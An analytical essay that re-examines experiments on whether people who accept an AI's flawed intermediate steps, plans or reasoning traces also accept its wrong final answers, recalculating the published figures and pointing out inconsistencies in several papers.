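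One likely reason sub-answers helped people in the 2022 experiment but hurt them here is that this AI's sub-answers support its verdict. When it wrongly judged the Travelling Church claim true, participants saw three sub-facts that it had also judged true, which looks like a good argument. T5's sub-answers could conflict with its final answer and so expose a mistake. The experiments also differ in other ways. For instance, only He and colleagues had participants commit to their own answer first.

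*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports a similar effect among people who used an AI assistant to check the factual accuracy of sentences. They tended to rely too much on the AI's overall judgement when they also saw its evidence and reasoning, or its confidence. This analysis covered only sentences on which the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, which was some indication that it might be wrong.

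### Whether checking each step protects people from wrong advice

He and colleagues conclude that a step-by-step procedure didn't improve reliance overall but can do better than a single judgement when the AI's advice is misleading. Their results for individual claims allow a check. Averaged over the three claims the AI got wrong and the seven it got right, the groups' final decisions were correct this often:

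| | Verdict only | Steps shown | Step by step | Step by step with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong (3 claims) | 34% | 24% | 34% | 32% |
| AI right (7 claims) | 86% | 86% | 80% | 74% |

When the AI was wrong, people who checked its steps one by one accepted its verdict about 66% of the time, as did people who saw only the verdict. People who were just shown the steps accepted it 76% of the time. Step-by-step checking therefore only offset the harm of showing the steps, and it also led people to reject more of the AI's correct verdicts.

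The average hides large differences between claims:

| Claim the AI got wrong | Truth | AI's verdict | Correct, verdict only | Correct, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Orient Express company's change of name to Belmond | true | false | 33% | 15% |
| The moth *Teldenia strigosa* | false | true | 9% | 26% |
| The Travelling Church | false | true | 59% | 63% |

Step-by-step checking helped with the two false claims and hurt with the true one, which suggests that it made people more willing to call claims false, regardless of what the AI advised. Across all ten claims, the step-by-step group also called more of them false (53%) than the verdict-only group did (46%).

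This would make sense because a claim is false if any part of it is false. A person who judges three parts therefore has three chances to find an error or wrongly think they have found one. Participants in the two step-by-step groups judged 73% of the sub-facts correctly. If their mistakes were independent, they would judge all three parts of a claim correctly 39% of the time.

People who check every step may reject a correct answer because they can't confirm one of the steps. One claim, about the Wampanoag chief Adrian Haynes, was true and the AI said so, but the passages didn't contain enough to settle one of the claim's three parts. In the verdict-only group, 80% of people made the right final decision, compared with 50% in the step-by-step group, which considered the unsettled part separately and could mark it "uncertain".

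The paper lists 62 people in the group that saw the steps and 60 in the step-by-step group, but the percentages for individual claims fit only if these numbers are swapped. This is probably a mistake and makes little difference to the comparison.

The exclusion rule matters more. He and colleagues removed anyone in any group who finished in less than 15 minutes. The verdict-only task involved far fewer judgements than the step-by-step tasks, so anyone who still spent 15 minutes on it may have been unusually careful, which could have made the verdict-only group look better than it should.

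### People who judge the steps well

In the same experiment, He and colleagues correlated how people handled the intermediate steps with how they handled the final answer. The correlation is easy to misread because the measure for the steps is called "appropriate reliance at intermediate steps", but it measures how well people check sub-facts without the AI, not how they rely on it. The formula in the appendix compares a participant's own judgement on each of the 30 sub-facts with the correct answer and averages the results. Participants made these judgements before they saw any of the AI's answers.

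The researchers compared this score with the other measures across everyone in the two step-by-step groups. They used Spearman correlations, which show how closely people's ranking on one measure matches their ranking on another.

| Correlation of sub-fact accuracy with | Coefficient | p |
|---|---|---|
| Team performance | 0.48 | below 0.001 |
| Agreement with the AI | 0.30 | below 0.001 |
| RAIR | 0.27 | 0.003 |
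| RSR | 0.09 | 0.34 |

People who judged the sub-facts well made better final decisions, and they more often took the AI's correct advice after first getting a claim wrong. But they showed no sign of being better at keeping a right answer when the AI contradicted it, as they should have been if judging sub-facts well protected people from wrong advice.

He and colleagues also split these participants into halves by their accuracy on sub-facts. The better half made 70% correct final decisions and agreed with the AI 78% of the time. The weaker half made 58% correct decisions and agreed 70% of the time. Since the AI was right on seven claims of ten, these figures determine how often each half accepted right and wrong verdicts:

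| | Better at sub-facts | Weaker at sub-facts |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts accepted | about 84% | about 70% |
| Wrong verdicts accepted | about 63% | about 70% |
| RSR | 0.56 | 0.55 |

The weaker half accepted right and wrong verdicts equally often. The better half accepted more right verdicts than the weaker half and slightly fewer wrong ones. RSR was the same in both halves, which each gave up a right answer nearly half the time when the AI contradicted it. The small difference in wrong verdicts accepted therefore probably arose before the AI's advice appeared, because people who are good with sub-facts more often start with the right answer.

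None of this shows that judging the steps well causes better final decisions. Someone who reads the passages carefully will do better on both the sub-facts and the claims, and the truth of a claim depends on its sub-facts. Having one group rate the passages was meant to provide experimental evidence by making those participants judge the steps more accurately. Instead, they judged the sub-facts less accurately than the ordinary step-by-step group, reported more mental effort and made the worst final decisions of any group.

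The correlations also don't show whether accepting a wrong sub-answer goes with accepting a wrong final answer. After participants saw the AI's answers on the sub-facts, they gave a verdict only on the whole claim. If someone had judged a sub-fact correctly but then deferred to the AI's wrong answer, the score would still count that sub-fact as correct.

### The direct test

To answer the question directly, an experiment would have to record separately whether each participant accepts each of the AI's intermediate results and its final answer. Each participant would need to see many wrong results of both kinds. Researchers could then compare acceptance of the two kinds across users and within each user.

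The result would also depend on the task. If a claim has three parts, anyone who accepts the AI's answers on all three has to accept its verdict or contradict themselves. A high correlation would then partly reflect people's ability to combine three answers and provide little evidence about their trust. A better test would include questions where a wrong step leads to a right answer by luck, and others where the steps are right but the final answer is wrong.

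Some errors are also harder to notice than others. According to *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), both people and language models have the most trouble detecting omissions, because they must notice that something is missing, whereas a contradiction or an invented fact is there in the text to find. When reasoning leaves out a step, all the steps a user reads and accepts may be correct.

No study seems to have directly tested whether users who accept more wrong intermediate results also accept more wrong final answers. Neither Xie and colleagues nor He and colleagues report a user-by-user correlation between the two. Several other experiments come close to testing this.

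In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had 125 students each check ten worked solutions to school maths problems. The students said whether each solution was correct and, if not, which step was wrong. Those who read the reasoning as plain text judged 73.5% of solutions correctly and named the wrong step with 66.1% accuracy. With an interactive diagram of the reasoning, the figures were 85.6% and 85.2%. So some students who read plain text rejected a flawed solution without finding the flaw.

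These scores are weaker evidence than they seem that students could tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. Nine of the ten solutions contained an error, so a student who rejected everything would have scored 90%, more than the average in any group. The diagram may have helped students find errors, as the figures for naming the step suggest, but it may also have made them more suspicious. One correct solution per student is hardly enough to separate these effects. The paper also reports the same test result (H = 13.12, p = 0.004) for judging solutions, naming steps and time taken, which is almost certainly a copying mistake.

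The design also can't measure the kind of correlation needed here. Students named a wrong step only after rejecting the solution, so they couldn't reject a step and accept the answer, or accept every step and reject the answer.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) compared help with the final answer to work on sub-tasks. They used a more recent model, GPT-5-mini, and the questions it was least confident about. People who saw the model's two likeliest answers, each with a short explanation, were more accurate than people who had no help, by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model got right and 5.3 points on questions it got wrong. The second difference was not statistically significant. Xu and colleagues call this pattern evidence of overreliance. It shows that people gained little where they most needed help, but their accuracy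 on those questions should have fallen if the model's wrong answers had misled them on balance.

In the other condition, the model split each question into sub-tasks, about nine on average, and gave people the ones where its confidence was below 0.8. The model then combined all the answers into a final one. Xu and colleagues report that the difference between questions the model got right and wrong didn't appear in this condition, and they attribute this to people not seeing the model's answers. But in describing their method, they say participants saw the model's proposed answers to the sub-tasks, so this explanation is doubtful. Because the model produced the final answer, the experiment can't show whether people who accept a wrong sub-answer go on to accept a wrong conclusion.

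The results still show that the quality of the steps can be only loosely related to the quality of the answer. On questions about long texts, accuracy was 25 points higher than for people working alone, but the model passed only 0.5% of those sub-tasks to people, so nearly all of the gain must have come from its own work. On questions about whether an AI was behaving deceptively, there was no gain. The model had split up the surface content of the conversations, such as gardening advice, and had created no sub-task for judging whether the AI's behaviour was suspicious. A person could therefore confirm that every step was correct without learning anything more about the final answer.

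*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) comes closer to the direct test. Participants say which step of the AI's reasoning contains an error, if any, and how the error affects the final answer. They also rate on a five-point scale how much they would rely on the reasoning when making a decision. Researchers could use these data to compare how much the same person relies on flawed reasoning when they catch the error and when they miss it. However, the rating covers the reasoning as a whole, and a person may distrust the reasoning but still believe the final answer.

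The public dataset from the fact-checking experiment, *User Interaction Dataset for paper "Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance"* (He, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025), contains the participants' decisions in the three-step task. Researchers could use it to check whether people accepted the AI's wrong verdict more often on claims where they had made the same mistake as the AI about a sub-fact. That would show the effect of sharing the AI's mistake, as distinct from accepting the mistake on the AI's word. But each participant saw only three wrong verdicts, too few to reliably estimate any one person's tendency to accept them.

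## Accepting an AI agent's plan and accepting its result

An AI agent carries out tasks such as booking a flight or paying a bill. Many agents first write a plan, an intermediate result that the user can check before the agent acts. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) asked people whether they trusted an agent's plan and then whether they trusted what the agent did with it. The fact-checking experiment did not record separate judgements of the intermediate and final results.

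The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI language model, in a simulation with no real money or bookings. The 248 participants, all recruited online, each did six tasks with it: trading currency, paying off a credit card, booking a TV repair, setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. The agent's plans were flawed for the first three tasks and perfect for the other three.

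About half of the participants could edit the plan, while the rest had to take it as written. Within each half, some could correct the agent's actions one by one, while others watched it act on its own. This made four groups of 60 to 64 people. The researchers expected that taking part in planning would help people judge the plan more accurately, and that taking part in the execution would do the same for the result.

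### How a flaw in the plan reaches the result

In the currency task, the user wants to buy 10,000 euros with dollars and then sell 5,000 dollars for euros. The agent's plan has two main steps, logging in to the account and making the trades, with each trade listed as a sub-step. The plan seems complete, but the agent turns each main step into exactly one action, so it logs in, buys the euros and stops without selling the dollars.

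A tutorial had explained the rule of one action per main step, and people who could edit the plan had a button for splitting a step in two. But only 10% to 13% of them completed both trades, and nobody in the other two groups did. People who could correct the agent's actions but not its plan could not add the missing step once the agent had started.

Other flaws did less damage. The plan for the TV repair ended with an unnecessary step, notifying the user, and the agent had no suitable action for it. The appendix to He and colleagues' paper shows the agent submitting the repair request a second time instead. Even so, 44% of the results in this task were correct when nobody could intervene.

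A perfect plan can also lead to a wrong result, so judging the plan correctly is not enough to judge the result. For the trip to Japan, the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the user's request, and only 6% of results were correct when it worked alone. Across all tasks and groups, about a third of the perfect plans led to a wrong result.

### What a score of 0.50 means

Participants answered yes or no when asked if they trusted that executing the plan could "provide a correct outcome based on the task instructions". They later answered the same question about the execution. The researchers turned these answers into two scores:

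- Calibrated trust in the plan = (perfect plans trusted + flawed plans distrusted) ÷ all plans
- Calibrated trust in the result = (correct results trusted + wrong results distrusted) ÷ all results

Both are shares of correct judgements. The averages were 0.50 for the plan and 0.64 for the result.

With three perfect plans and three flawed ones, a person would score 0.50 by trusting every plan or by trusting none, and would average 0.50 by flipping a coin. The results for each task show which of these the participants resembled. For people who couldn't edit the plans, every plan in a given task had the same rating, so the score shows how many of them trusted it. The table gives the figures for the 63 people who could change neither the plan nor the actions.

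| Task | Plan | Trusted the plan | Correct results | Calibrated trust in the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency trades | flawed | 89% | 0% | 0.48 |
| Credit card payment | flawed | 79% | 78% | 0.78 |
| TV repair | flawed | 90% | 44% | 0.51 |
| Alarms | perfect | 94% | 95% | 0.94 |
| Flights | perfect | 87% | 98% | 0.89 |
| Trip to Japan | perfect | 81% | 6% | 0.37 |

Across the two groups that couldn't edit the plans, people trusted 87% of the flawed plans and 87% of the perfect ones, so their trust gave no indication of whether a plan was flawed.

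He et al. similarly conclude that plausible plans misled people into trusting the agent. They also report that people's trust was better calibrated when the plan was good, citing a correlation of 0.72 between a plan's quality and calibrated trust in it. But this correlation is mostly a product of the scoring, because people who trust almost every plan will score well whenever the plan is perfect and badly whenever it is flawed. The correlation between a plan's quality and trust itself was only 0.06.

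Trust in a plan was more closely related to how risky people thought the task was (−0.29). The three tasks with flawed plans were also the ones that people in a pilot study had considered riskier, so some of the distrust of flawed plans may have come from caution about money rather than from noticing the flaws.

Pay may also have mattered. Participants earned an extra 5p for each perfect plan and each correct result, but nothing for judging either accurately. People who could change nothing therefore had no financial reason to read the plans closely. Those who could edit the plans did have one, but their average score was also 0.50.

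### The strict standard for a good plan

The researchers rated plans from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as good. A plan rated 4 covers the whole task but has a missing or wrong detail, and a plan rated 3 has at least one step that doesn't match the action needed. Participants who trusted either kind of plan received the same mark as those who trusted a plan that left out part of the task.

The standard also doesn't quite fit the question, because participants said whether the plan could lead to a correct outcome, but the score compares their answer with the plan's rating. The credit card plan was rated 3 because it lacked a step for looking up the full card number. According to the appendix, the agent can't complete the task correctly without this step, yet the results table lists 78% of the unassisted attempts as correct. Most people who trusted this plan were right about the outcome and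 still lost the point. Those who trusted the Japan trip plan gained a point, although the outcome was nearly always wrong.

If trust in the plan were scored against the actual outcome, the credit card task's score in the group that could change nothing would rise from 0.21 to about 0.66, and the trip's would fall from 0.81 to about 0.23. The average over all six tasks would barely move, from 0.51 to about 0.53. These estimates assume that, within each task, people's trust in the plan was unrelated to whether their own attempt succeeded. The strict standard therefore affects which tasks people seem to judge well, but it doesn't explain the low average.

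### Judging the results

People did better with results than with plans. They scored 0.64 on average, while someone who trusted every result would have scored about 0.52, since 52% of results were correct.

The group that could not change anything trusted about 90% or more of the correct results in the alarm and flight tasks. They trusted 52% of the wrong results in the currency task and 61% to 68% of those in the travel task. So they could partly tell correct results from wrong ones, but the comparison is between different tasks, and a missing trade is probably easier to notice than an itinerary that doesn't quite match a long request.

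### Editing the plan and correcting the actions

The table shows the averages for the four groups. The scores for trust in the result leave out tasks where a participant had made the plan worse.

| | No involvement | Could correct actions | Could edit plan | Could do both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated trust in the plan | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Calibrated trust in the result | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
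| Plan quality (1 to 5) | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| Correct results | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

Involving users did not improve how well their trust matched the correctness of either the plan or the result. In the alarm task, people who could edit the plan did significantly worse at trusting it only when it was correct. Some had damaged a perfect plan and then trusted their own version.

Of the 121 people who could edit the plans, 104 changed at least one. On average, they made the plans slightly but significantly worse. They improved the currency plan from 2.0 to about 2.35, but lowered the quality of all three perfect plans. For the alarms, they also got fewer correct results (75% and 82%, compared with 95% and 89% in the groups that couldn't edit). The true effect may be a little worse, because the researchers excluded four people who had produced more than three low-quality plans, which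 only someone able to edit could do.

Being able to correct the agent's actions helped most with the trip to Japan, where the share of correct results rose from 6% to 23% among people with a fixed plan. He and colleagues conclude that taking part in execution helps more consistently than taking part in planning. That comparison is fair, but correcting actions significantly raised the share of correct results only in the trip task. People who took part in both stages had the highest share of correct results overall, though their two-point lead over people who took part in neither was not significant. Taking part also required more mental effort and lowered people's confidence.

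One participant's comment may help explain why editing had so little effect on trust: "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)." People have to notice that a plan is flawed before they can fix it, and the editing tools didn't help them notice.

### Whether the same people trusted both

The paper gives averages for trust in the plan and trust in the result, and correlates both with the quality of the plan, but not with each other. It doesn't report whether the people who trusted a flawed plan also trusted the wrong result.

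In the group that couldn't change anything, 56 of 63 people trusted the flawed currency plan, and 33 trusted the result, which was wrong for everyone. At least 23 people must therefore have trusted the plan and then distrusted the result. This shows that people who accept a flawed plan can still reject its result, at least when they can see what the agent did.

Of the 56 people who trusted the plan, between 26 and 33 (46% to 59%) also trusted the result. To know whether trusting the plan made a difference, we would have to compare this rate with the rate among the seven people who distrusted the plan. Anywhere from none to all of those seven may have trusted the result, so the figures are compatible with a strong link, no link or a reverse one.

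The data released as *User Interaction Dataset for CHI 2025 paper "Plan-Then-Execute"* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) could settle the question for these participants. Comparing across users would be feasible with 248 people, although each was initially given only three flawed plans and saw only a few wrong results. Testing for a link within each user would be harder. People distrusted only about one plan in eight, so many probably never distrusted a flawed plan and would have nothing to compare.

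### Trust in planners and in a talking car

People can judge plans better when they can check every step. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, had 30 people judge plans for a puzzle in which a robot moves balls between rooms. The study varied whether the plans were correct. One planner, a conventional search program, was always right, while the others used GPT-4o, a language model, and were right half the time.

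Before learning whether a plan was correct, people rated their trust at 5.7 out of 7 for the search program and 4.0 for the basic GPT-4o planner. They also judged 76% of the GPT-4o plans correctly, compared with the 50% they would have scored by accepting or rejecting all of them. They earned a bonus for accurate judgements. The puzzle also gives the starting position, the goal and the rules, so anyone patient enough can trace where each ball ends up. Participants in the currency task, by contrast, had to remember how the agent converted steps into actions.

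Chen and colleagues also found that people's accuracy rose to 88% when GPT-4o's plans came with explanations. But each explanation stated whether the plan was correct, and people read it before deciding, while those using the basic planner had to decide before they were told. The improvement therefore shows little about whether explanations help people find errors for themselves. Another version let people choose a point from which GPT-4o would rewrite the plan. Their trust was somewhat higher and their judgements somewhat less accurate than with the basic planner, but neither difference was statistically significant. The study covered only plans, so it can't show how trust in a plan relates to trust in its result.

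All four groups in the agent experiment saw a plan, so it could not show whether seeing the intermediate steps raises trust. *Effects of Intermediate Feedback from Agentic LLM In-Car Assistants During Multi-Step Processing* (Kirmayr et al., 2026) tested this with 45 employees of a car company, who sat in a mock-up car and gave a voice assistant requests such as finding a route with a charging stop. One version of the assistant announced its planned steps and what it found as it worked, while the other stayed silent until it had finished.

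People put slightly more trust in the version that gave updates, by about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale (p = 0.042). They rated each version only once, after four tasks. The researchers told them that the study was about how the assistant gave feedback, not how well it performed. All the responses were scripted and their correctness did not vary, so the increase in trust came from how the assistant presented its work.

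## Reasoning shown beside the answer: exam problems and moral judgements

Many recent language models write out long working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Some products show users the whole trace and others a summary, so people often see a model's intermediate results whether or not they asked to. Seeing the working might help them notice a wrong answer, or it might just make them more likely to believe any answer.

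Palod and colleagues tried to separate these effects using problems in maths, physics and chemistry from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. They recruited high school graduates, who had the background to follow an explanation but usually couldn't solve the problems themselves. The answers came from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model released in 2025. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five displays:

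- the answer alone
- the answer with R1's full reasoning trace
- the answer with a summary of the trace, written by a second model
- the answer with a one-sided explanation of why it was correct
- the answer with a two-sided explanation, giving reasons why it might be correct and reasons why it might not

A third model, DeepSeek V3, wrote both kinds of explanation afterwards, without access to R1's working. For the one-sided kind, it was instructed to explain why the answer was correct, even when the answer was wrong.

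One problem is to evaluate an integral. R1's trace runs to several hundred words and includes several checks of individual steps before reaching option A, which is correct. The one-sided explanation is a tidy proof of the same result. In the two-sided explanation, the reasons against option A are mostly possible mistakes, such as forgetting to divide by two, none of which R1 had made.

The table shows how well people judged the answers, half of which were wrong. Precision is the share of accepted answers that were right, so it equals 100% minus false trust. Recall is the share of right answers that people accepted, and accuracy is the share of all judgements that were correct. The last column can be calculated from recall and accuracy.

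| Display | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 53.3% | 60.9% | 53.8% | about 53% |
| Full trace | 57.9% | 76.0% | 60.4% | about 55% |
| Summary of trace | 55.4% | 64.6% | 56.2% | about 52% |
| One-sided explanation | 56.2% | 75.0% | 58.3% | about 58% |
| Two-sided explanation | 59.1% | 67.7% | 60.4% | about 47% |

### Whether traces persuade without informing

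Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative". They say both lead people to accept more answers, whether or not they are correct, and only the two-sided explanation helps people tell right answers from wrong ones.

With traces, acceptance of right answers rose from 61% to 76%, while acceptance of wrong answers barely changed. If traces only persuaded people, both would have risen. People who saw traces were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with d' rising from about 0.2 to 0.6, slightly above the 0.5 for two-sided explanations. They were also more lenient, with c falling from about −0.2 to −0.4. Their false trust was 42%, compared with 47% for the answer alone.

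The one-sided explanation fits the researchers' description better, since people accepted wrong answers most often when they saw it. But even with that explanation, acceptance of right answers rose more than acceptance of wrong ones.

Elsewhere in the paper, Palod and colleagues directly report the acceptance rate for wrong answers, which was 54.2% with the answer alone and 54.0% with traces. These figures differ slightly from those above because the two sets of results seem to count slightly different numbers of participants. They also write that only the two-sided explanation brought false trust below the level for the answer alone, but in their results all four displays did.

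Members of the same group repeated the claim in a stronger form. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2026) cites the experiment as showing that people who see traces or summaries are more likely to accept incorrect answers than people who see only the answer, but neither set of figures supports this.

Their broader argument is more persuasive. They trained models to find routes through mazes, using the steps of a standard search algorithm as the reasoning trace. A computer can check every step of such a trace, and they found only a loose relation between a valid trace and a correct route. Models trained on traces from the wrong mazes found routes at least as well as models trained on the right ones. So a user who carefully checks a trace may learn less about whether the answer is correct than they expect.

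However, a loose relation can still be useful to someone with no other evidence, and the maze models are very different from R1 working on exam problems. Readers may also notice things other than whether the steps are valid. For example, a trace that keeps changing direction might make them suspicious of the answer. Palod and colleagues didn't test what people noticed.

How well readers can check the working also matters. The school maths solutions that Zhou and colleagues used had four to seven steps, and a student could recalculate each one. Few of the exam participants could have done the same with R1's calculus.

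### Problems that people already knew how to solve

Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew the solution immediately, might be able to solve the problem with more time, or couldn't solve it. Palod and colleagues report accuracy and false trust for each of these levels. The groups differed in how often they claimed to know the solution immediately. The counts, inferred from the reported percentages, are 35 of 192 problems for people who saw only the answer and 11 of 200 for the trace group.

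People who know the solution don't need an explanation, and those who saw the answer alone judged 80% of such answers correctly. The imbalance therefore made the answer-alone group look better than it otherwise would have. Leaving these problems out gives the following results:

| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 52% | 58% | 47% |
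| Full trace | 74% | 53% | 60% |
| Summary of trace | 63% | 54% | 55% |
| One-sided explanation | 72% | 59% | 57% |
| Two-sided explanation | 68% | 47% | 60% |

The experiment was meant to study these cases, in which people can't readily check the answer. Here the group shown traces accepted fewer wrong answers than the group shown only the answer, and many more right ones. This makes the claim that traces only persuade look even weaker.

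I would not go so far as to say that traces work well, though.

People who saw only the answer did slightly worse than guessing on these problems, which is probably chance and makes every other display look better by comparison. The displays may also have affected how participants rated their own knowledge. They rated their knowledge of each problem before seeing the AI's answer to it, but after the first problem they had already seen R1's traces, and those pages of calculus may have lowered their later ratings.

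### How much 25 people per group can show

Each group judged about 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones. If every judgement were independent, the margin of error on the difference in how often two groups accepted wrong answers would be about 14 percentage points. The true margin is wider, because each person judged four wrong answers and a trusting person may accept all of them.

The seven-point fall in acceptance of wrong answers with two-sided explanations is well within that margin. The seven-point rise in accuracy with either traces or two-sided explanations is also within its margin of about ten points. The 15-point rise in acceptance of right answers with traces is only just outside its margin of 13. Palod and colleagues report no significance tests for any of these comparisons, although they describe the rise in false trust as significant.

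The choice of problems adds more uncertainty. Four of the eight problems were the same for everyone, and two of those had wrong answers. Half of the judgements of wrong answers therefore concern just two problems, so one unusually convincing mistake could have shifted the results. The experiment can't establish that traces inform people, but it supports that claim more than the opposite one.

The evidence on leniency is firmer. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) had 752 people act as hiring managers. Each person assessed 40 candidates, deciding once alone and again after seeing an AI's recommendation. One group saw only the recommendation, a second also saw a brief version of the AI's reasoning, and a third also saw a long version.

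For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI had the same information: ratings of education and experience. For the other 20, participants also saw a rating of each candidate's personality fit, and the researchers told them the AI didn't have it. The table shows how often final decisions agreed with the AI.

| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same information as the AI | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
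| More information than the AI | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |

Showing the AI's reasoning raised agreement with the AI by one to four points, and the length of the reasoning made no detectable difference. The effect was larger when people had information that the AI lacked, which is when they had the most reason to overrule it.

The researchers conclude that the reasoning crowded out people's own knowledge, because the extra rating improved accuracy by 18.2 points without reasoning but only 16.2 points with brief reasoning and 15.0 with long reasoning. Part of this difference may come from the starting point. They also report that reasoning made people slightly more accurate on the first 20 candidates, which left less room to improve, so a smaller gain doesn't necessarily mean worse final decisions. Agreement rates also don't show how much of the extra agreement was with wrong recommendations,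 so this experiment is better evidence about how readily people agree than about how well they tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

### Arguments for and against an answer

In the exam study, people who saw traces were as accurate as people who saw two-sided explanations, but they accepted more right answers and rejected fewer wrong ones. If the figures hold up, two-sided explanations would be the better choice where accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one, and traces would be better where the opposite is true.

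Compared with one-sided explanations, two-sided explanations, which add the case against an answer, lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 11 points and of right answers by 7. People became slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones and considerably more cautious overall. The reasons against an answer often listed mistakes that R1 hadn't made, so some of their effect may have come from reminding people that the answer could be wrong.

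One-sided arguments can also make people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) studied common-sense multiple-choice questions. Arguments in favour of an answer raised people's ratings of implausible wrong answers but lowered their ratings of highly plausible right ones, which narrowed the gap between the two. This may differ from the exam study's result because people could already judge the common-sense answers themselves. An argument had little to add when the answer was obviously right, and a poor argument may have raised doubts.

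*Adjust for Trust* (2025) suggests showing the case against an answer only when the user's trust is high. It predicts that this would reduce overreliance without an equal rise in underreliance, and would work better than showing counter-arguments every time. This seems a sensible way to avoid making cautious users more cautious, but the system would have to tell when trust is too high for a given answer, since a user's trust may be high because the answer is right.

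### Finding the reasoning helpful

The exam study also offers some evidence on whether people who accept flawed reasoning accept the wrong answer that comes with it. After judging each answer, participants said whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached it. The published percentages again fit whole numbers of answers, from which one can work out how often people accepted wrong answers:

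| Display | Reasoning rated helpful | Reasoning rated unhelpful |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 84% (43 of 51) | 22% (11 of 49) |
| Summary of trace | 71% (44 of 62) | 18% (7 of 38) |
| One-sided explanation | 60% (49 of 82) | 50% (9 of 18) |
| Two-sided explanation | 45% (30 of 66) | 50% (15 of 30) |

Among people shown a reasoning trace, those who found it helpful accepted 84% of wrong answers and 89% of right ones. Those who found it unhelpful were much better at telling the two apart, accepting 22% of wrong answers and 53% of right ones. Palod and colleagues similarly conclude that people get worse at spotting wrong answers as explanations get more convincing.

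There are three reasons to interpret these results cautiously. People can find a trace helpful without believing it, because it can show them where the model went wrong. They were also asked about the trace after judging the answer, and those who had just called an answer wrong may have been reluctant to praise the reasoning behind it. Finally, the table pools everyone's answers, so some of the pattern may come from some people being more lenient than others.

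The pattern is also missing for the explanations that DeepSeek V3 wrote afterwards. People rated the one-sided explanations helpful 83% of the time, more than any other display, but those ratings were a poor guide to whether they accepted the answer. This is easy to understand for two-sided explanations, because a helpful one may give people a reason to reject the answer. It is harder to explain for one-sided ones, though the sample is small, with only 18 wrong answers whose explanations people rated unhelpful.

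### Moral verdicts with altered reasoning

Most of the exam participants had no answer to compare with the AI's, but people usually do have an opinion on moral questions. For *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues showed each of 800 online workers a picture and a short description of a social situation, with an AI's step-by-step reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was morally wrong. The situations came from a dataset in which annotators had labelled each one acceptable or unacceptable. The AI's verdict matched the label in half of the cases.

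The researchers began with reasoning that two annotators had checked for errors. They left some of it unchanged and altered the rest by removing an important step (omission), making one step conflict with another (contradiction), or adding a detail that was in neither the picture nor the description (hallucination). Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. They then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

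| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 16% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Hallucination | 66% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

About three in five people didn't report the missing step. The researchers acknowledge that some of these people may have noticed the gap and thought the step too obvious to need stating.

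Omissions also seem to be the most common error in models' ordinary output, which would make this a practical problem, but their frequency is unclear. The paper reports omissions in 56% to 68% of the reasoning from six models. A later check with the same prompt found errors of any kind in only 23% of the reasoning from one of those models, GPT-5.2. The higher figures may be percentages of the errors rather than of all the reasoning.

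### Agreement with the verdict

Across participants, agreement and trust correlated at 0.82. Reporting an error correlated at −0.29 with agreement and −0.45 with trust. Park and colleagues infer that people's trust mainly reflects whether they like the verdict, and that people who agree with it are less likely to examine the reasoning.

The first inference gets strong support when the results are divided by whether the verdict matched the dataset's label:

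| Reasoning | Reported an error, verdict matched | Reported an error, verdict didn't match | Agreement, verdict matched | Agreement, verdict didn't match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4% | 27% | 5.86 | 2.54 |
| Omission | 31% | 48% | 5.15 | 2.81 |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% | 4.62 | 2.45 |
| Hallucination | 51% | 78% | 4.68 | 2.07 |

When the reasoning had no errors, agreement was 3.3 points lower if the verdict contradicted the label than if it matched. Errors in the reasoning had a much smaller effect, lowering agreement by 0.7 to 1.2 points when the verdict matched the label and by less than half a point, if at all, when it didn't.

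The second inference is doubtful. When the verdict went against the label, people reported more errors in faulty reasoning, but they also reported errors in clean reasoning about seven times as often. Comparing the two rates gives a d' for omissions of about 1.3 when the verdict matched the label and 0.6 when it didn't. For contradictions, the figures are about 1.9 and 1.5. This evidence suggests that people who were likely to dislike the verdict were more willing to call the reasoning faulty, but no better at telling faulty reasoning from clean. The exact values of d' are uncertain because the 4% comes from only about four people.

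Calling these reports false alarms may also be unfair to the participants. If a verdict seems plainly wrong to them, they can reasonably suspect a flaw in the reasoning too, even if they can't find it.

### Missing an error and accepting the verdict

Park and colleagues also found that people who missed an error agreed more with the verdict than people who caught one (4.08 compared with 3.30) and trusted the system more (3.12 compared with 1.99). At first, this appears to be direct evidence that people who accept flawed reasoning also accept its conclusion.

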